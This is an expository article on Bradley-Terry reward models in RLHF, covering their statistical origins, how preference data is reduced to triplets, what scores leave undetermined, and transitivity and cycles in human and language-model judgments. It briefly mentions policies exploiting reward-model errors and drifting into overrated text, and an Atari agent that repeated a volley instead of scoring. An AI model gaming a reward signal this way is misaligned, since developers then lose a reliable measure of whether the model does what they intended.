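# Bradley-Terry reward models: what they assume about preferences, how they are fitted, and what is lost when the preference data is set aside

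## How pairwise preferences become a reward signal

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is trained on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. To turn these choices into a score for each response, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

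The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions.

### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

For some tasks, a programmer can write down the reward, such as a point for winning a chess game. Nobody has a formula that separates a kind letter of condolence from a clumsy one, so developers ask people. Asking which of two letters is better demands less of people than asking them to grade each one from 1 to 10, because they don't have to use a consistent scale. One person's 7 is another's 5, and the same person may grade more harshly at the end of a shift.

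The experiments that made comparisons the standard choice involved simulated robots and Atari games, not text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to control the robots and play the games. They showed contractors two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

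They also tested whether the algorithm learns worse from comparisons than from exact reward totals. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to the exact totals and another to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that predicting them directly was hard. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests partly on how people judge and partly on this numerical advantage, but the evidence for the numerical advantage comes from robot tasks, which are quite different from written prose.

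Comparisons have a further practical advantage for language models. In the early recipe described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers first train a model on good answers and then on preferences between answers. Good answers are expensive to write, and people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. But a comparison carries only relative information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

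### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Lambert gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other is a plan with headings, numbered steps and a rule of thumb at the end. Suppose an annotator prefers the plan. This section explains how that choice becomes part of a reward signal.

The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team first trained GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts so that it would answer requests. Models trained this way then wrote most of the responses that annotators judged. The team hired about 40 contractors as annotators and, to save time, had them rank four to nine responses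 at once. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

To build the reward model, the team took the demonstration-trained model, removed its last layer and had it output a single number, the score, instead of the next word. Training on the sleep comparison would slightly raise the formatted plan's score and slightly lower the one-sentence answer's. The scores of responses similar to either one would move in the same direction as its score.

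The language model is then trained using the reward model's scores. During this training it is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses. Ouyang and colleagues gave the policy another 31,000 prompts without human labels. For each prompt, the policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the policy towards higher scores. At this stage the reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgments, and the algorithm doesn't use the sleep comparison or any other comparison directly.

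A policy that chases the score alone can drift into text that the reward model overrates, since the reward model learned from a limited range of responses. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score and π_ref the starting model. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain response, the penalty on that response is 2.3β. On average the penalty equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one lets it chase the score.

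The recipe worked well by its designers' standard. Annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses, and some evidence suggests they should. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

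### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a score and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, the margin. In symbols, for a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

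Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the sleep plan scores 2.4 and the one-sentence answer scores 1.4, the margin is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the plan about 73% of the time. Scores of 101 and 100 would give the same prediction. A margin of 0 gives a prediction of 50%, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula in different units, with a margin of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

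Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. Real preferences may not follow that formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats it as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and attributes its usefulness to the simple training objective it provides.

### Where the method came from

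In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that when people compare two items, such as weights or specimens of handwriting, each item has a position on a mental scale and their judgments vary around it. The share of people who pick one item over the other then indicates how far apart the two are. Thurstone soon applied the method to things no instrument can measure, for example by asking which of two statements about capital punishment was more favorable. He modeled the variation in judgments with a bell curve. Replacing it with a logistic curve gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

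The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had that formula by 1929. He used it to rate tournament players from their wins and losses, and he worked out a step-by-step procedure for finding the ratings that best explain the results. Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank items when each block of an experiment contains only some of them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce extended the principle to choices among more than two options, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

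*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces reinforcement learning's notion of reward to the study of animal behavior, and its mathematics to control engineering, where success has a clear definition. RLHF combines these with a philosophical tradition, running from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham to Ramsey, that treats preferences as measurable quantities. Lambert and colleagues argue that the combination carried over assumptions that few people in the field examine. They note that some economists doubt that preferences can be measured in this way, or even that they exist as more than a convenient device for describing behavior.

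Christiano and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2017, citing Bradley and Terry as well as the Elo system. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as summarizing or continuing a text in a given style. InstructGPT extended it to general requests in 2022, and OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods.

### What a preference record contains

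The standard training record is a triplet, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The textbook adds that a dataset may also hold longer rankings, numerical ratings, critiques or annotations tied to particular rules. Annotators could record much more about a single comparison than the triplet holds.

| Field | What it can hold | Does the triplet keep it? |
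|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request, with any earlier conversation | Yes |
| Responses | The two texts | Yes |
| Direction | Which response the annotator preferred | Yes, as the order of the two |
| Annotator | An identifier, sometimes background details | No |
| Strength | "Slightly better" up to "much better" | No |
| Tie | "Equally good" or "cannot compare" | No |
| Reason | A note, a critique, flags for particular faults | No |
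| Time | The date, or the seconds spent deciding | No |

Annotators routinely record several of these fields. Lambert describes a common five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used in early work at Anthropic, that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic's interface also let annotators add notes, but the eight-point answers were reduced to a binary signal for training. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it made something up or gave harmful advice. They used these answers to evaluate their models. The reward model's training objective contains only the prompt, the two responses, and which one was preferred.

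Christiano and colleagues kept slightly more information. They recorded how the preference was divided between the two clips, so a tie counted as half a vote for each. When a contractor said that two clips were impossible to compare, they left the pair out of the database.

Annotators in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so dropping the annotator's identity loses more information than it would if they nearly always agreed.

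### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Preference-based reward models are now used alongside other sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two of these together with RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. With rubrics, a language model grades the response against a list of explicit criteria, and the training code combines the grades into one number.

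These newer methods can improve performance substantially without using comparisons in the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. One of its runs, which did not use the drift penalty, raised an NVIDIA model's score from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering.

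Preferences are still used where no checker can verify the answer, mostly for conversation, tone and general helpfulness. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, October 2026) describes a specialist "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data.

The kind of reward model has changed. As late as December 2025, in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained a conventional one, a 72-billion-parameter language model that outputs a single number and is fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) instead uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA's stated reason, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), is that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and make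 it harder for a policy to exploit their errors. It cites three studies from 2025 for this, one of them by its own researchers. *GLM-5* (2026) also finds generative models harder to exploit, but noisier, and combines them with fixed rules and conventional reward models.

Human comparisons remain useful after the switch to generative reward models. NVIDIA trained the one for Nemotron 3 Nano on human preference datasets and synthetic safety data, and rewarded it for matching the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. The Chinese laboratory StepFun, in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), trained its generative reward model on preference pairs with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry objective.

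Rubrics can also draw on comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people were hardly better than chance at predicting which of two research reports readers preferred. It used human preference pairs to train a model that writes a separate rubric for each question, and these rubrics did substantially better.

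AI systems now supply many of the preference labels, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Similarly, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as systems whose developers appear to build rubric-like criteria into training, often with only partial documentation.

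## The latent score and the choice probabilities it can represent

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every response has a fixed score and that an annotator's impression of the response varies at random around that score. The annotator picks whichever response makes the better impression at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. Statisticians call the score latent because nobody observes it directly, and they infer it from the choices.

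### A fixed score plus random noise

Suppose an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and forms the impressions

$$U_1 = r_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad U_2 = r_2 + \varepsilon_2$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and the ε terms are independent random noise. The annotator prefers response 1 when U₁ is larger than U₂, which happens when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than the margin r₁ − r₂. The choice probability therefore depends on the margin and on how the difference between the two noise terms varies.

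The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Write a for e^(r₁) and b for e^(r₂). Then the chance that U₁ falls below a value t is exp(−a e^(−t)), and the chance that U₂ does is exp(−b e^(−t)). Response 1 wins if U₁ lands at some value t while U₂ lands below it. Adding up over all values of t gives

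$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} a e^{-t} \exp(-a e^{-t})\,\exp(-b e^{-t})\,dt = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The two sleep answers have scores of 2.4 and 1.4, so a is about 11.0, b is about 4.1, and the probability is again 0.73.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen justifications for the formula. One of them, given by Thompson and Singh in 1967, explains why impressions might follow a Gumbel distribution. It treats an impression as built from many small reactions. If the reader averages them, the impression follows a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model. If only the strongest reaction counts, the impression follows a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of reaction, which leads to Bradley-Terry.

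Pairwise comparisons can't confirm this account. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) explains that noise affects them only through the difference between two noise terms, and different kinds of noise can produce the same differences. For example, the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, which would suit a reader who judges every answer by its worst flaw, gives exactly the same pairwise probabilities. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to let people choose among three or more responses at once.

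### Normal noise makes little difference

Thurstone's model replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. The two use different units, but rescaling brings them close together. *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* (Camilli, 1994) gives 1.702 as the factor that minimizes the largest gap between the curves. With this factor, the gap is less than one percentage point everywhere.

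| Margin | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% |

The models' predictions diverge in the last row. With a margin of 6, Bradley-Terry predicts that annotators will pick the lower-scoring response about once in 400 comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts about once in 4,700. A single surprising label on a very unequal pair therefore affects the scores more in a Thurstone fit. Hamilton and colleagues nonetheless report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes a construction by H. Stern that yields either model, depending on the value of one parameter.

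The shape of the noise therefore matters little for most purposes. Both models share a much stronger assumption, that one number per response is enough to predict every comparison involving that response.

### The odds must multiply

The odds of one response over another are the chance that it wins divided by the chance that it loses. Under Bradley-Terry they equal e raised to the margin. Margins add up, since the margin between A and C is the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. Odds therefore multiply:

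$$\text{odds}(A \succ C) = \text{odds}(A \succ B) \times \text{odds}(B \succ C)$$

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Each preference has odds of 4 to 1, so any Bradley-Terry scores that match both rates must give A over C odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 94.1%.

Now suppose that annotators actually prefer A to C 85% of the time. These preferences are perfectly orderly. A is the favorite, C comes last, and the vote is most lopsided between the best and the worst. But 85% corresponds to odds of only 5.7 to 1. The margin between A and C would have to be 1.73 to match the direct votes and 2.77 to match the two steps through B. The Bradley-Terry model is misspecified here, and switching to Thurstone's wouldn't help, because it requires 95.4%. A clear ranking is therefore not enough for the model to hold. (Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats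 C and C beats A, violate the rule more severely.)

Hamilton and colleagues take an argument for multiplying odds from a 1983 paper by Jech. Suppose A and C never meet, but A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8. We count a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a win for C if both results go the other way, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. We ignore the other outcomes, so the odds for A over C are 16 to 1, the product of the two 4-to-1 odds. Jech called this the "one and only one correct way" to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. Multiplying odds is a sensible guess when there are no direct comparisons, but the argument gives no reason why direct comparisons should agree with that guess. They might not agree if, for example, annotators choose between A and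 B on accuracy but between A and C mostly on tone.

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the rule also works in reverse. If the odds multiply for every three responses, suitable scores can be found by giving one response a score of 0 and every other response the logarithm of its odds against that one. So for responses that annotators compare in all possible pairs, the model can represent the choice probabilities if and only if the odds multiply and no probability is 0 or 1. This condition is demanding. For an InstructGPT ranking of nine responses, for example, the model has only eight free margins to match 36 choice probabilities.

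How much a mismatch matters depends on what developers do with the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is true if a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, but training a policy with the drift penalty also uses the size of the differences between scores. The ideal policy under that objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 1, scores that match the two 80% steps multiply A's probability relative to C's by 16, while scores that match the direct votes multiply it by 5.7. With β = 0.5, the factors are 256 and 32.

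### The condition for any preference dataset

Real datasets don't contain every pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give a condition that also applies to these incomplete datasets. They start from the comparison records instead of assuming that scores exist, because the people or AI systems labeling the pairs may not choose by any latent score.

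Let P(x, y₁, y₂) be the probability that a record has prompt x, preferred response y₁ and rejected response y₂. Their Proposition 4.2 states that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice probabilities if and only if there is a positive function h such that

$$P(x, y_1, y_2) \,/\, P(x, y_2, y_1) \;=\; h(x, y_1) \,/\, h(x, y_2)$$

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds of y₁ over y₂ in the records. The right side splits those odds into one number for each response, and a response must keep the same number whatever its opponent. The score is the logarithm of h. In the example above, setting h to 1 for C makes it 4 for B and 16 for A, but the direct comparisons between A and C require 5.7 for A. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the condition holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws for a given prompt.

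If annotators never compare A with C, the two 80% figures fit the model perfectly, and 94.1% is an untested prediction. The data can only contradict the model if the comparison graph contains a closed loop, such as A to B to C and back to A. When each response appears in just one comparison, there are no loops. A separate score for every response could then reproduce any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the data can't test the Bradley-Terry assumption if scores are assigned this way. The assumption has an effect only because a neural network has to score all the responses with the same parameters.

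### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same number to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states that only differences in reward are identifiable. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the added number can differ between prompts. If r(x, y) fits the data, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits it equally well for any function c of the prompt.

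A sleep plan that scores 2.4 is not necessarily a better answer than a condolence letter that scores 0.9. The preference comparisons don't determine the gap between the two scores, which depends on the network's starting weights and on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another.

Policy training nevertheless pools these scores, because its objective is an average over prompts. The constant c(x) adds the same amount to the exact average whatever the policy writes, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But it causes problems when a procedure compares raw scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below 1. Subtracting a single baseline from all scores also leaves prompt-specific constants that add noise to training. Some algorithms instead subtract the average score of several responses to the same prompt, which removes the constant.

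Another remedy would be to compare responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues point out the Bradley-Terry formula allows. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, labels on these comparisons would be at least as accurate on average as labels on same-prompt comparisons, because the responses tend to differ more in quality. But the proof assumes that one scale of quality covers all prompts, and in their experiments existing reward models supplied the labels instead of human annotators. It remains unclear whether people could sensibly compare the quality of, for example, a sleep plan and a condolence letter.

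The unit of the score is also a convention. If the noise were twice as large and the scores twice as far apart, annotators would make the same choices. The standard formula fixes the size of the noise and lets the scores absorb the rest. This causes trouble if some prompts are harder to judge than others. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, compare the practice to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. They write a more general formula,

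$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{(v_A^2 + v_B^2)/2}}\right)$$

in which v measures how variable people's evaluations of each response are. Standard reward models set every v to 1. Take two prompts for which the true gap in quality is 2. If v is 1, annotators choose the better response 88% of the time. If v is 2, they do so 73% of the time, and a standard reward model will learn a margin of 1.

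Sun and van der Schaar suggest learning v along with the score. That is difficult if all the responses to a prompt are equally hard to judge, because the choices then determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise. Separating the gap from the noise would require other information, such as recorded strengths of preference. Unlike the additive constant, the score's unit affects the policy. The drift penalty has the same weight for every prompt, so training moves the policy further on prompts where annotators judge consistently, even if the differences in quality are no larger.

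### Scores without repeated matches

A chess rating summarizes a player's record over many games. The closest equivalent for language models is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from competing models. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. With that much data, each model's Bradley-Terry score has a clear meaning.

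A response in a reward model's training set usually appears in one comparison, so a dataset of 100,000 responses may contain only 50,000 comparisons. The number needed to estimate N separate scores grows at least as fast as N log N, which is on the order of a million for a dataset of this size. InstructGPT's data was denser because each response was compared with three to eight others, but all of a response's comparisons came from the same ranking.

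The reward model gets around this by predicting the score from the text. Sun and colleagues compare it to a sports analyst who rates a new team from its players and funding before its first match. They prove that, with enough comparisons, a suitable neural network's scores approach the true scores up to an additive constant. Their theorem assumes that true scores exist and that they vary smoothly with the features the network uses.

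The score of the one-sentence sleep answer therefore depends mainly on how similar responses were judged. One annotator saw that answer once and rejected it, which is little evidence of how often others would reject it. The network estimates the score largely from other short answers, other answers about health, and whatever other similarities it has learned to use. If the network represents two answers almost identically, it gives them almost the same score, even if people would easily tell them apart.

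### Three readings of the noise

A choice probability of 73% for the sleep plan can mean three different things, depending on where the randomness in annotators' choices comes from. Sun and colleagues observe that the papers that brought the formula into RLHF didn't explain the source of this randomness, which affects what a margin measures.

Each annotator may be inconsistent, so that the same person, judging the pair afresh many times, would pick the plan 73% of the time. A large margin then means that the person's preference is strong compared with their own inconsistency. This is close to Thurstone's interpretation.

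Another explanation is that annotators disagree, each with a settled opinion, and 73% of them favor the plan. Sun and colleagues' main derivation takes this form. Each response has a score shared by all annotators, each annotator adds a personal bias for or against it, and the randomness comes from which annotator is selected. The margin then depends on how many annotators favor the plan, and is the same whether they care a great deal or hardly at all.

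Disagreement among annotators yields the Bradley-Terry formula only if their biases behave like independent Gumbel noise. But someone who likes short answers probably likes most of them, so that person's biases are probably not independent from one answer to the next. Suppose 85% of annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, each favoring A over B with odds of 16 to 1 and B over C with the same odds, while the other 15% always prefer the reverse order. Overall, annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C about 85% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent all three probabilities.

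The remaining possibility is that one response really is better and annotators get it wrong 27% of the time. The margin then measures how easy the difference is to see, so a misspelled first word could produce a larger margin than a subtly wrong drug dose. Sun and colleagues adopt this reading, treating labels as noisy reports of a true score that become more accurate as the gap widens. But some errors, such as clicking the wrong button, have nothing to do with the gap. Suppose true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and 5% of labels are flipped by accident. If the records show 80% for A over B and for B over C, they will show 91.5% for A over C, below the 94.1% that the formula requires.

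The 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators is compatible with all three readings. If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement between two labels would mean that about 84% of labels on each pair favored the same response. That 84% could be the share of people who hold the majority view, the share of labels that are correct, or the share of occasions on which a typical annotator makes the same choice. Researchers can distinguish these by asking the same person to judge a pair twice, asking several people to judge it, and checking the answers against an independent standard. A dataset of triplets with one label per pair and no annotator identifiers doesn't allow any of these checks.

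## Transitivity: what the model requires and what preferences show

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers response A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Annotators don't always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities, in three grades. All three apply when annotators choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also choose A over C at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires the share choosing A over C to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two shares, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger one.

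Suppose 80% of annotators choose A over B and 70% choose B over C. The share who choose A over C then decides which conditions hold:

| A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | No | No | No |
| 60% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 85% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90.3% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is a cycle, because C beats A.

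Bradley-Terry scores always satisfy all three conditions. If A beats B and B beats C, both margins are zero or positive. The margin between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either one. The logistic curve rises with the margin, so A's chance of beating C is at least as high as A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. This is strong transitivity, which implies the two weaker conditions. The same argument works for Thurstone's model and any other model that applies a rising curve to the difference between two scores.

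The converse fails because strong transitivity only sets a minimum for how often A beats C, here 80%, while the rule that odds multiply requires exactly 90.3%. The model's requirement can also be mild. If A beats B and B beats C 55% of the time each, A only has to beat C 60% of the time, though *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the model as assuming that A beats C "with high probability".

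Weak transitivity is what matters for ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Scores can therefore put the responses in the right order in the 60% row, even though they get the percentages wrong, but no scores can do so in the 40% row, because its majorities form a cycle.

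### Where cycles come from

A single person can produce a cycle by weighing several qualities at once. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some took the larger prize when the chances were nearly equal, but took the better chance when the chances differed more. The same could happen with answers to a medical question. Suppose answer A contains one factual error and is hard to read, B contains two and reads better, and C contains three and reads best. An annotator who overlooks a difference of one error will choose C over B and B over A, but will notice the two extra errors in C and choose A over C.

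*Back to Blackwell* (2026), citing Tversky, describes reducing several objectives to a single metric as one of the most common causes of intransitivity. Collecting more labels from this annotator wouldn't remove the cycle. A reward model would have to score accuracy and readability separately and weight them differently depending on which two answers the annotator is comparing.

A group's pooled preferences can be intransitive even if each member's are transitive, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) both make this point with a similar example.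 If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on how much people agree. If a large group ranked three responses at random, the majorities would form a cycle about 8.8% of the time. Adding responses creates more triples that could form a cycle, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* proves that, under a random-ranking assumption, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real annotators share many opinions, such as that a correct answer is better than a wrong one, which makes cycles rarer.

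Finally, cycles can arise from sampling noise. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, and each pair gets one vote, the three votes form a cycle 7.5% of the time. For three equally good responses, the figure is 25%. These cycles disappear as votes accumulate, and the Bradley-Terry model is designed to average over them.

People's judgments of model answers are noisy enough for this to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If all pairs were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that participants pick their usual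 favorite about 80% of the time. Someone with a fixed ranking who chose this way on every pair would produce a cycle in 16% of triples.

The right treatment of a cycle therefore depends on its cause. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) assumes that cycles come from noise. It has an AI judge compare every pair among several responses and treats a label that appears in many cycles as a probable error. This makes sense if the responses have one correct ranking. In Condorcet's example, however, none of the three annotators' labels is an error, and reversing any link in the cycle would overrule two of the three people.

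The frequency of cycles can hint at their cause. *TASTE* (2026) had five designers rank four AI-generated graphic designs for each prompt, then checked whether the majority preferences between pairs of designs formed a cycle. It argues that a weak shared taste plus individual noise should produce fewer cycles than random rankings, while factions with conflicting but consistent tastes should produce more.

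### Human votes on language models

The best test of whether human preferences are transitive would have many annotators compare every pair among three answers to one prompt. The large measurements instead come from Chatbot Arena, where votes cover many prompts and researchers treat models, rather than individual answers, as the items being compared.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) starts from 57,477 of these human votes and keeps 15,001 decisive ones, covering 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part of the results, which no set of scores can reproduce, came to 3.5%. To see how much of this noise alone would produce, the researchers simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the simulations had a cyclic part as large as the real one, so the departure from Bradley-Terry is probably real, but it is small. It also needn't involve actual cycles,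 because three models that can be ranked consistently still contribute to the cyclic part if their odds don't multiply as Bradley-Terry requires.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that, in 1.8 million Arena votes, people's choices between two versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores imply. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. This could break strong transitivity without creating a cycle. For example, people might prefer a new version to the old one 65% of the time and the old one to a rival 55% of the time, but prefer the new version to the rival only 60% of the time. That satisfies moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity. Correcting for similarity improved predictions of new votes but barely changed the leaderboard's order.

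Neither study shows that people's preferences among three answers to the same prompt are cyclic. Model A may beat B mainly on coding questions, while C beats A mainly on creative writing. A cycle between models could then arise even if the votes on each prompt were transitive, as in Condorcet's paradox but with prompts in place of annotators.

### Choices made by language models

Researchers have measured cycles more directly in language models, which can judge thousands of pairs cheaply. These results matter for reward models because AI systems now supply many preference labels, but the results do not measure human preference.

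Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but ran their transitivity test on AI judges. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two public datasets. These percentages depend on which cases the researchers count. A judge that flipped coins would violate transitivity in 25% of all triples, but in 50% of the triples where it had chosen A over B and B over C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that violations are strongly correlated with how much a judge's verdict depends on the order of the two answers, so some violations have nothing to do with quality.

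Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, collecting 20,000 choices from each model across 200 films. Depending on the model, 3.8% to 12.7% of the triads in which all three pairs had been compared formed cycles, violating weak transitivity. When Jee and Shaw simulated choices from each model's fitted Bradley-Terry scores, 16.1% to 19.9% of triads formed cycles. They conclude that the models choose more coherently than Bradley-Terry assumes, making Bradley-Terry a conservative approximation.

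That conclusion needs some qualification, because Jee and Shaw ran the models at temperature 0, which largely removes randomness from the output. When they repeated a comparison ten times, even the least consistent model gave its usual answer 96% of the time on average, and three models never varied. The simulation adds noise that these models hardly have, so we would expect it to produce more cycles. A Bradley-Terry fit also treats every real cycle as noise, so cycles in the data increase the number of simulated ones. The cycles that remain are the more interesting result, because randomness can explain few of them.

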